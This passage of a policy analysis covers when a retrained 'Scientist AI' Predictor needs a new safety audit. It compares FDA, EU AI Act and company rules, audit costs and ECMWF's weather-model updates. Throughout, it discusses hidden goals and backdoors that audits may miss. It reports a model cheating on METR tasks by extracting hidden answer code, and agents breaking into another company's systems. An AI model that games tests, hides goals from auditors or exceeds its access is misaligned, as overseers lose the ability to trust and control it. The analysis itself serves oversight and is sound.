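The April dataset may include the observed effects of the January network's answers, but those effects must not influence which future Predictors the developer selects. But the proof by Bengio and colleagues concerns a single run with a fixed dataset. Between runs, people decide which records to add, how to change the training recipe and when to retrain. A laboratory might, for instance, retrain early whenever a forecast has hurt one of its sponsors. Even if each run followed the rules, the series as a whole could then favour forecasts that sponsors like. Their paper also leaves the exact relationship between Requirement 3.36 and the formal definition of consequence invariance to future work.

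The laboratory still needs to check forecasts against what happens. It could do so without rewarding influence by scoring only forecasts that it kept secret until the outcome was known. A secret forecast about a clinical trial cannot change the trial, so a network can score well only by predicting the result accurately.

Such scores come from events after the dataset closed, so the laboratory could not use them to choose between checkpoints. Using them once to decide whether to deploy a finished network seems compatible with the deployment gating rule if the laboratory sets the pass mark in advance.

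## When do existing rules require a changed model to be assessed again?

Regulators of medical software let a manufacturer set the pass mark before it retrains a model. European law and AI companies' policies have different rules for which changes require a new assessment. Nobody wrote these rules for a scientific world model, and a laboratory that uses its Predictor only for its own research may fall outside all of them. The rules still show which signs of danger people have chosen to act on.

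To compare the rules, suppose the April dataset has 5% more records than the January one and the training recipe is unchanged. The April run starts from new random weights, as LawZero's design requires.

### Approving a retraining before it happens

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes a medical device must judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the manufacturer usually has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This works for a device that changes every few years, but it is slow for a model retrained every quarter.

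A manufacturer can avoid repeated applications by using a predetermined change control plan. It describes future changes in its first marketing application, and the FDA authorises them in advance, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled device* (2024) explains. The FDA's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

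Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan has three parts. The table gives an invented example of each part, first for software that detects eye disease and then for a Predictor.

| Part of the plan | Eye-disease software | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retraining on photographs from new cameras | Retraining with up to 10% more records and the same recipe |
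| How to develop, validate and introduce them | Rules for choosing photographs; minimum sensitivity and specificity on a sealed test; how clinics receive the update | Rules for new records; pass marks for harm estimates; how to return to the old version |
| Their likely effects | Accuracy might fall for some patients | Harm estimates might fall, or hidden agency might appear |

An early device with such a plan was Caption Guidance, which helps users position an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020.

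Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether each update meets the limits. Covered changes don't need a new application, but Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that the guidance also describes changes that still do. Under the invented plan, the April network could enter service without a new application if it passed every test.

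This approach has an advantage for a Predictor, because every retrained network must pass the tests, however small the change in the data. The laboratory also commits to its tests before seeing the results, so it can't relax them after a failure. The plan should also limit the total change since the first version, to prevent bio-creep.

However, a network with a hidden goal could pass a protocol that measured only accuracy. The protocol would also lack any better methods for finding hidden goals that researchers developed later, unless the laboratory added them.

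### When does European law treat a changed system as new?

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, critical infrastructure or medical devices. The provider must show that its system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A system that later undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new and must be assessed again.

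CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines which changes count as substantial. A substantial change must be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", and must either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. CERRE is a research centre, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft contributed support or comments.

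One of CERRE's examples closely resembles the April retraining. A company regularly retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of job applications, and this retraining may slightly change how well the software works for different groups. CERRE treats this as an unclear case. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidance on it.

The laboratory could remove much of the doubt by describing future retraining in its first assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A frozen Predictor doesn't learn in that way, but the definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes. The laboratory could probably rely on that definition instead, as long as the new network stayed within the limits of the original risk assessment.

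Providers therefore have a reason to define the first assessment broadly, because this leaves them fewer changes to assess later. A broad definition is reasonable if the assessment includes tests for each future network, but much less reassuring if the provider merely writes that it expects to retrain.

After a substantial modification, the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. CERRE takes this from the Commission's general guide to product rules. The principle works well for a machine with a new motor and the same brakes, but retraining from new random weights could affect any of a network's answers.

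#### A planned change can affect other systems

**Example: one update and three hospital systems**

CERRE imagines a hospital in which system A estimates each patient's risk from surgery. System B uses the estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation.

The provider of system A retrains it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The retraining is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range their providers tested, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

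A Predictor that screens the actions of other AI systems could cause the same problem. Even a correct change to its harm estimates could affect a system whose designers had adjusted it to the old estimates. The laboratory should therefore test the April network together with any system that uses its answers.

#### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly to allow time for technical standards, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Arthur Cox reports that the start date for areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

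Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* notes an exemption for systems already on the market that have had no significant design changes. A provider relying on this exemption would have to decide whether retraining is a significant design change, which is a separate question from whether it is a substantial modification.

### When does more training create a new general-purpose model?

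The AI Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

A Predictor may not count as a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A Predictor only outputs probabilities, and the guidelines exclude models that can only simulate weather or physical systems. But they include any model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so a Scientist AI that answered questions across the sciences might qualify, especially as its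 Explainer generates statements.

Suppose it does, and another company modifies the January network. That company takes on a provider's duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission asks whether:

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

Computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training examples. If the company continued from the January weights and trained only on the new records, it would use about 5% of the original computation, well below the limit. Even six such updates would together use only about 30%. A company that exceeded the limit would have to document only its modification, although it would have further duties if the original model posed systemic risk.

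The one-third criterion does not apply to the original developer, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. For the developer, the European Commission treats a large pre-training run and all later work on the resulting network as a single model. The laboratory's position therefore depends on how it retrains:

| April run | Computation, compared with January | Likely status for the original developer |
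|---|---|---|
| Continues from the January weights on the new records | About 5% | The same model |
| Starts from new random weights on all the records | About 105% | A new model |

The second row is an inference from the wording, since a fresh run is a new pre-training run. A fresh run looks safer for a Scientist AI than continued training, but it requires more paperwork. A model could develop a hidden goal during continued training and still legally count as the same model.

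Even if a changed model counts as the same model, its developer must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, continue to assess that risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What makes a new model "similarly safe or safer"?

The strictest duties are for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, contains the rules on dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

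The Code allows a developer to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer does "not reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario".
- Its scores on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities are no higher, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
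- There are "no known differences in the model's capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, as opposed to an ability to do so.

The reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment. But a model that was already on the market when the Code came out can also be the reference, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A long series of comparisons could therefore start from a model that nobody had assessed under the Code.

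If the new model meets the conditions, the developer has fewer duties:

- It does not need outside experts to evaluate the model before release.
- It does not have to give independent evaluators free access afterwards.
- It can skip the routine six-monthly update of its report to the EU's AI Office, if the model meets the conditions for every risk.
- It does not have to publish a summary of that report.

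The developer must still assess the risks before putting the model on the market, but may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. It must also justify to the AI Office its comparison with the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to carry out the duties it had skipped. This requirement resembles reopening every claim in a safety case that depends on a discredited test, but six months is a long time to leave a possibly dangerous model in use.

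With 5% more data, the April network would probably qualify. It might be slightly better at science, but the laboratory would have no particular reason to expect a new kind of risk. The laboratory could then omit the outside evaluation, even though outsiders might find something its own staff missed.

The Code does recognise the problem of hidden goals, listing "goal-pursuing" among the propensities that can create systemic risk. The developer must update its report if a model's propensities change materially, and must complete a full assessment before release if the change is deliberate. But a developer neither intends hidden agency nor knows about it. If nobody looked for it, the April network could meet all three conditions and still have hidden agency.

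### What do AI companies require of themselves?

The companies' first policies used growth in computation to trigger new tests. In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better training methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, used a twofold increase. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

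A laboratory that retrains from scratch with 5% more data each time would need 15 retrainings to double its training computation, 29 to quadruple it and 37 to increase it sixfold. A limit based on computation alone would therefore leave many new networks without a new assessment. Anthropic's three-month rule would have required tests in April because three months had passed since January.

Later policies depend more on judgements about capability:

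- **Anthropic.** Its October 2024 policy required a full assessment of models that were notably more capable than the last one assessed. The indications were a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way in 2026, when it reused an earlier risk profile for Opus 4.8.
- **OpenAI.** Its April 2025 framework covered every new frontier model it planned to release. It covered smaller updates if they brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and existing models if new conditions of use made the old assessment inapplicable.
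- **Google DeepMind.** Its September 2025 framework called for another assessment of a later version if that version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

Companies often revise these policies, and OpenAI overhauled its safety controls in August 2026, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply. Each company decides whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment, mostly from its own tests.

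Under the 2025 wording, the April network would probably count as a small update and need no full assessment unless its scores rose sharply. If the developer called it a new frontier model, OpenAI's rule would cover it even if its scores had not changed, so the label could matter more than how the weights had changed.

### Would any of these triggers reveal a hidden goal?

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | Evidence accepted | Who decides first | April network with 5% more data |
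|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | A change outside the plan that could affect safety | The tests in the plan | The manufacturer, within limits the FDA set | No new application if the plan covers it and it passes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Risk assessment, tests and technical documents | The provider | Unclear, unless the provider planned for it |
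| Commission's compute criterion | Another company's modification uses over a third of the original computation | An estimate of computation | The company that made the change | Not triggered by 5% of further training; does not apply to the original developer |
| Code of Practice | A material change in capabilities, propensities or conditions of use | Risk scenarios and quick tests for the lighter duties | The developer, who reports to the AI Office | Probably "similarly safe" |
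| Companies' 2025 policies | A new frontier model or a large gain in capability | Mostly the company's own tests | The company | Probably no full assessment |

Most of these triggers depend on capability, intended use or computation, and a hidden goal could appear without changing any of the three. The Code also mentions propensities, but a developer usually has to assess a model to discover that its propensities have changed, so a trigger that relies on knowing this may come too late.

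#### Why might capability and computation still be good triggers?

Computation is easy to measure. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, and a regulator can check the figure without having to determine the network's goals. The European Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but values it as a single number that providers can calculate fairly easily. No comparable measurement exists for hidden agency. AuditBench's investigators often missed planted behaviour even when they could examine a model's activations.

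Capability also affects how much harm a hidden goal could do. A Predictor with little knowledge of toxins can't mislead people about them as effectively as one with extensive knowledge. Intended use matters too, because a wrong estimate is more dangerous when it controls a guardrail than when it ranks ideas for a seminar.

Requiring a full assessment after every small change could also make people less safe, because a developer might postpone a retraining that would correct a dangerous error or add recent evidence about a drug's side effects.

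#### What do they miss?

These arguments justify using capability and computation to decide how thorough an assessment should be, but they are less convincing as reasons to skip one. The chance of a bad training run doesn't necessarily depend on how much data the developer added. Language models trained with the same recipe on the same data have differed in which harmful requests they refused, and none of the computation limits would distinguish those runs.

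A limit of one third can also miss narrow fine-tuning, which can cause broad misbehaviour in language models with very little additional training. This can happen even if the model's capability scores stay the same.

The laboratory can combine the two approaches. The Code requires light tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, and lets each developer define those points by time, computation, stage of development or other conditions. The laboratory could make the end of every training run a trigger point. Even after a run with no new data, it would then test the model's harm estimates and compare the model with a fixed early version. How much further the audit went would depend on capability, intended use and computation, but an unexplained shift in the light tests would lead to a full audit.

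## How does the cost of auditing limit how often the model can be updated?

While auditors examine the April network, people keep using the January one, whose data keep getting older. A longer audit gives the auditors a better chance of finding a flaw, but it also leaves users with outdated answers for longer.

### How long do evaluators get?

Nobody has audited a Scientist AI, so the published figures are for audits of language models. Most of them measure how long outside evaluators had access to a model before its release. Companies also run their own tests, so a full audit may take longer.

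*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of two Claude models each had one week. METR received an early checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before release. The Future of Life Institute recorded the longest continuous access each company had given an evaluator, relying mainly on the companies' own survey answers.

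| Model or developer | Access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 1 week | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 week each | Charnock and colleagues |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | At most 2 to 3 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | At most 3 to 5 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI (Grok-4) | Over 5 weeks at most | Future of Life Institute |

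The EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most evaluations, not as a strict minimum. Under the Code, evaluations should also have enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers who can fix faults in the tests.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less of access can find obvious problems using existing tools, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. A laboratory that audits a frozen Predictor avoids this last problem unless it has to repair the network.

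Some recent assessments are much larger. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its work from the inside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months. They will spend those 24 person-months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. However, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes a researcher who calls the assessors' access very narrow and notes that none of them can read the company's internal messages.

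Financial costs are harder to find. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and let it use their models for free. Its work therefore has no price that a laboratory could budget for.

### Which costs return with every version?

A laboratory pays for some audit work once and for other work after every training run.

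| Work | When the laboratory pays for it |
|---|---|
| Writing test questions and measuring the correct answers | Once, until the questions wear out |
| Reviewing the training code | Once, and again for any part that changes |
| Checking the new records and the log of the run | For every version |
| Testing harm estimates and investigating differences from older versions | For every version |
| Fitting probes and crosscoders to the new weights | For every version, with the same labelled examples |

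If F is the yearly cost of building tests, V the cost of auditing one version and n the number of versions a year, then:

cost per version = F/n + V

Suppose auditing takes a fixed 900 staff-days a year (F) plus 100 for each version (V). Auditing nine versions a year then takes 1,800 staff-days, or 200 per version. Auditing 21 versions takes 3,000, or about 143 per version. More frequent updates therefore reduce the work per version but increase the yearly total.

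Auditors can also need to build new tests sooner than planned. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to use an existing set of software tasks to measure the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher estimate was far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. METR concluded that none of its figures was a robust measurement.

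A Predictor has no tools to search a test environment for the answers, but its tests would still become less useful as new records appear and auditors reuse the tests.

### How many versions fit into a year?

A simple model shows where the delay comes from. Suppose training takes T days and a full audit takes A days. The laboratory closes the dataset when training begins, and one team audits one version at a time. The next network trains during the current audit, so that it is ready when the team is free. Then:

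versions per year = 365 / max(T, A)

age of the data at release = T + A

age of the data at replacement = T + A + max(T, A)

With 10 days of training and a 40-day audit, the laboratory can release about nine versions a year. The data are 50 days old when a version enters service and 90 days old when the next one replaces it, for an average age of 70 days over the year.

The table keeps training at 10 days and varies the audit.

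| Length of the audit | Versions per year | Age of the data at release | Age at replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days, as for outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36 | 17 days | 27 days |
| 28 days, or 20 business days | 13 | 38 days | 66 days |
| 40 days | 9 | 50 days | 90 days |
| 120 days, about as long as Apollo's work at OpenAI | 3 | 130 days | 250 days |

Faster training hardly helps once the audit is the slower step. If training took one day instead of ten, the laboratory could still release only nine versions a year, with data 41 days old at release.

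A second audit team would double the number of versions to 18, but each audit would still take 40 days, so the data would be 50 days old at release and 70 at replacement. Halving the audit to 20 days would also allow 18 versions, and the data would be 30 days old at release and 50 at replacement.

These figures assume that every version passes. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), an evaluation expert describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again. For a Predictor, a fix means another training run. If a network fails at the end of its audit, the replacement needs at least 10 days of training and 40 of auditing. By then the data in the version people are using will be 140 days old, even if the laboratory finds the cause of the failure immediately.

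### What does a lighter check give up?

The laboratory could fully audit only every fourth version and compare each of the other three with earlier versions, which takes 10 days per version. Checking four versions would then take 70 days of the team's time, so the team could check about 21 versions a year.

METR did something similar for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model that followed GPT-5. It built on its earlier evaluation of GPT-5 and judged the newer model a low-risk incremental improvement, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". (Affordances are the things a model's surroundings allow it to do.) The argument is reasonable for the dangers METR was considering, such as automated AI research, which depend heavily on capability. A retrained Predictor would meet the same three conditions every time, because it keeps its architecture, training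 recipe and permitted uses. Meeting them would therefore give the laboratory no evidence about whether a particular run had produced hidden agency.

**Example: a cycle of four versions**

The audit team starts work on version 1 on day 0.

| Version | Check | Days in use | Age of its data while in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full audit, 40 days | 40 to 50 | 50 to 60 days |
| 2 | Comparison, 10 days | 50 to 60 | 20 to 30 days |
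| 3 | Comparison, 10 days | 60 to 70 | 20 to 30 days |
| 4 | Comparison, 10 days | 70 to 110 | 20 to 60 days |

The average age of the data falls from 70 days to about 38, but people use a fully audited version for only 10 days in every 70. Version 4 is in use the longest because it has to stay in use while the team audits version 5.

A shorter check gives weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. Suppose the team can compare 75 answers a day with measurements. If no failures occur, the 3/N rule supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 after 40 days (3,000 answers), but only below 1 in 250 after 10 days (750 answers). Results from older versions can partly make up for the smaller sample.

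For hidden agency, suppose 1% of training runs produce a dangerous network, a full audit catches 70% of these, a comparison catches 30%, and neither raises false alarms. About 0.3% of networks that pass a full audit are then dangerous, compared with 0.7% of those that pass a comparison. Over a year, the expected number of dangerous versions in service rises from 0.03 to 0.13, partly because there are more versions. The expected time with a dangerous version in use rises by a smaller factor, from about 1.1 days to 2.4, because most versions serve only briefly.

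A missed flaw that arose by chance will probably disappear with the next version, but one caused by an error in the recipe will return. If a programmer introduces such an error before version 2 and the comparisons miss it, users will receive flawed answers from day 50 until the audit of version 5 ends on day 110. That audit has a 30% chance of missing the error too, in which case the flaw could last another 70 days.

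If the audit finds the error, the laboratory may have to return to version 1, whose data will be 120 days old. The laboratory should therefore keep the last fully audited version ready for use.

### How does a weather centre update its model?

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) retrains and checks a scientific predictor that people rely on every day. This predictor, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a neural network that forecasts the weather from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. It predicts physical quantities such as temperature, so it is much narrower than a Scientist AI.

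*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes how ECMWF ran early versions of AIFS four times a day from October 2023 before relying on it. The dates below are for the model that produces a single forecast, though ECMWF also runs one that produces a range of possible forecasts.

| Version | In operation from | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 25 February 2025 | First operational version |
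| 1.1.0 | 27 August 2025 | Correct a fault in rain and snow forecasts |
| 2 | 12 May 2026 | New variables, and a new analysis |

The long trial did not prevent a fault from reaching users, and the corrected version arrived six months after the first.

ECMWF saves effort before the final tests. According to slides by ECMWF (2026), developers trained trial models for version 1 on a coarse grid of about one degree, then trained the most promising designs at about 30 kilometres, and only then validated the final candidate more rigorously. A laboratory could likewise train small Predictors on its new records to look for errors in the training recipe. It would still have to audit the full-sized network, because that network comes from a separate training run.

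#### Which tests did version 2 have to pass?

ECMWF changed its physics-based forecasting system in May 2026, which also changed the analysis that AIFS starts from. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new versions with scorecards, which list the change in forecast skill for many variables, regions and forecast lengths.

Version 2's error in Arctic temperatures near the ground was up to 30% higher than the old version's when each started from the analysis of its own time, but version 2 did better when both started from the new analysis. ECMWF released version 2 despite the Arctic problem because the old analysis would soon be unavailable, and the old version would have done worse with the new analysis.

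The laboratory faces the same choice of comparison. It should ask both how the January network performed in January and how it would perform on the questions people ask in April.

Version 2 then ran as a release candidate so users could test its output before it replaced version 1.1. ECMWF had planned to start this phase in late March and allow about one working month for it. The phase started on 14 April, according to ECMWF, and lasted four weeks until the switch. The physics-based system ran in parallel for 12 weeks.

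Parallel running is especially informative for weather, because forecasters learn the outcome within days. Four weeks with four forecasts a day provide 112 starting points, although neighbouring ones are closely related. But many of a Predictor's estimates, such as the risk from a toxin that nobody has released, can never be compared with an outcome.

#### What do the tests leave out?

The scores missed some errors even in the physics. In version 1.1, air moved up and down too strongly near the top of the atmosphere. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that version 2 represents this circulation better, but that the improvement did not directly lead to better scores. Somebody had to use a separate diagnostic to look for the problem.

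None of these tests checks for hidden goals. This omission seems reasonable for a model with a narrow output, but a Scientist AI would answer questions about people, weapons and its own effects. A laboratory that copied ECMWF's procedure would have a good test of accuracy but would still need the rest of the audit.

### What is the risk of keeping an old version?

An old version can get worse without any change to its weights. When Clare and colleagues gave the first version of AIFS the new analysis, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. They also found that training on more recent data improved the forecasts.

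But a model with old weights can remain useful if it receives current information as input. ECMWF trained version 1.0 on data that ended in 2022, more than two years before the model entered service. It could still forecast the weather because every forecast began with a new analysis. Recent evidence in the context of a question can help a Predictor in the same way.

**Example: a guardrail with old knowledge**

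In March, a journal publishes an easier way to make a toxin. Given this paper, releasing a particular answer has a 30% risk of harm. The January network has not been trained on the paper and estimates the risk at 2%. With the same 1% baseline and threshold of 1 as in earlier examples, the Scaffold releases the answer.

The paper takes 50 to 90 days to reach the network in use if every version gets a 40-day audit, and 20 to 60 days with the cycle of four versions. But on the day of publication, the laboratory can already add the paper to the context of every question about this toxin, or refuse such questions until the next version is ready.

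These remedies work only if somebody notices that the paper matters. Frequent retraining is most valuable for the many findings that nobody singles out.

### Ways to save time

#### Batching

The laboratory could collect new records for several months and add them in one update. ECMWF (2026) plans to release AIFS updates alongside those of its physics-based system, so users can prepare for both at once. Fewer updates also mean fewer chances of a bad training run. But the model's data get older between updates, and if a large update changes the answers unexpectedly, auditors have more possible causes to examine.

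#### Auditing before training ends

The team can start the audit before the network is finished. If it spent 10 of its 40 days checking the code and new records before or during training, only 30 would remain afterwards. It would still audit nine versions a year, but each version's data would be 40 days old at release instead of 50.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to start auditing early. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which agents broke into another company's systems, because the problem arose earlier in development. A Predictor without tools poses less danger during training than such agents do. If auditors inspect the Predictor's checkpoints, Requirement 3.36 still limits how the laboratory may choose between them.

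Some checks need not follow the release schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed four companies over the same four weeks, with access to their most capable internal models. A laboratory could invite a similar review of its training code and access rules once a year, and measure each new network between reviews.

#### Automation

Suppose running tests and reading the results takes 30 of the audit's 40 days, and software cuts this to 5. The audit then takes 15 days, which allows about 24 versions a year, each with data 25 days old at release. Even if the software took no time, human judgement would still take 10 days.

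Deeper access to a model can also save time. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators need fewer samples if they can see the probabilities behind a model's answers. A Predictor already returns a probability, so one query replaces many samples.

Automation is less reliable at deciding what a result means. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than twentyfold depending on how people treated the cheating. AuditBench's automated investigators also missed many planted behaviours. For a retrained Predictor, software seems best suited to repeating known tests and finding differences between versions, which leaves people more time to investigate those differences.

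#### A narrower permitted use

The laboratory could let its own researchers use each new version to rank hypotheses after a 10-day comparison, but use only fully audited versions to screen the actions of other AI systems. In the cycle of four, the researchers would have data about 38 days old on average. The screening system would get a new version every 70 days, with data that is 50 days old at release and 120 days old when the version is replaced.

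The most dangerous use would therefore rely on the oldest data. Accepting this would be safer than running a guardrail on a lightly checked network, provided that the laboratory adds urgent findings to the model's context.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that minor updates might need only their lightest level of outside access, in which evaluators see a model's answers but not its internal activity. They also say that methods limited to this access have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Auditors should be able to inspect a Predictor's new weights, however small the change in the data.

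### Does competition shorten audits?

Companies gain from releasing a model early, and Charnock and colleagues list making release deadlines easier to meet as one benefit of a short evaluation. Frequent releases leave little time for long evaluations. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A team that started a 20-business-day evaluation of the first model at its launch would still have been testing it when the second came out.

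A developer may also release a model that a particular evaluator has not tested. The UK's AI Security Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch. ITPro also cites reports that the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their 22 September models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The companies had not confirmed this.

Developers sometimes accept a delay, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In June it had also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and it planned a general release in the following weeks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI objected to making this process permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The objection has some merit, since an outdated model has real drawbacks, but OpenAI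 also has a commercial interest in releasing quickly.

LawZero's non-profit status may reduce the pressure to shorten audits, but some would remain if users preferred a rival model with more recent knowledge. A laboratory can protect its auditors by setting a minimum audit length before training starts and requiring a written reason for any exception. Canada and Germany could make such a minimum a condition of their funding.
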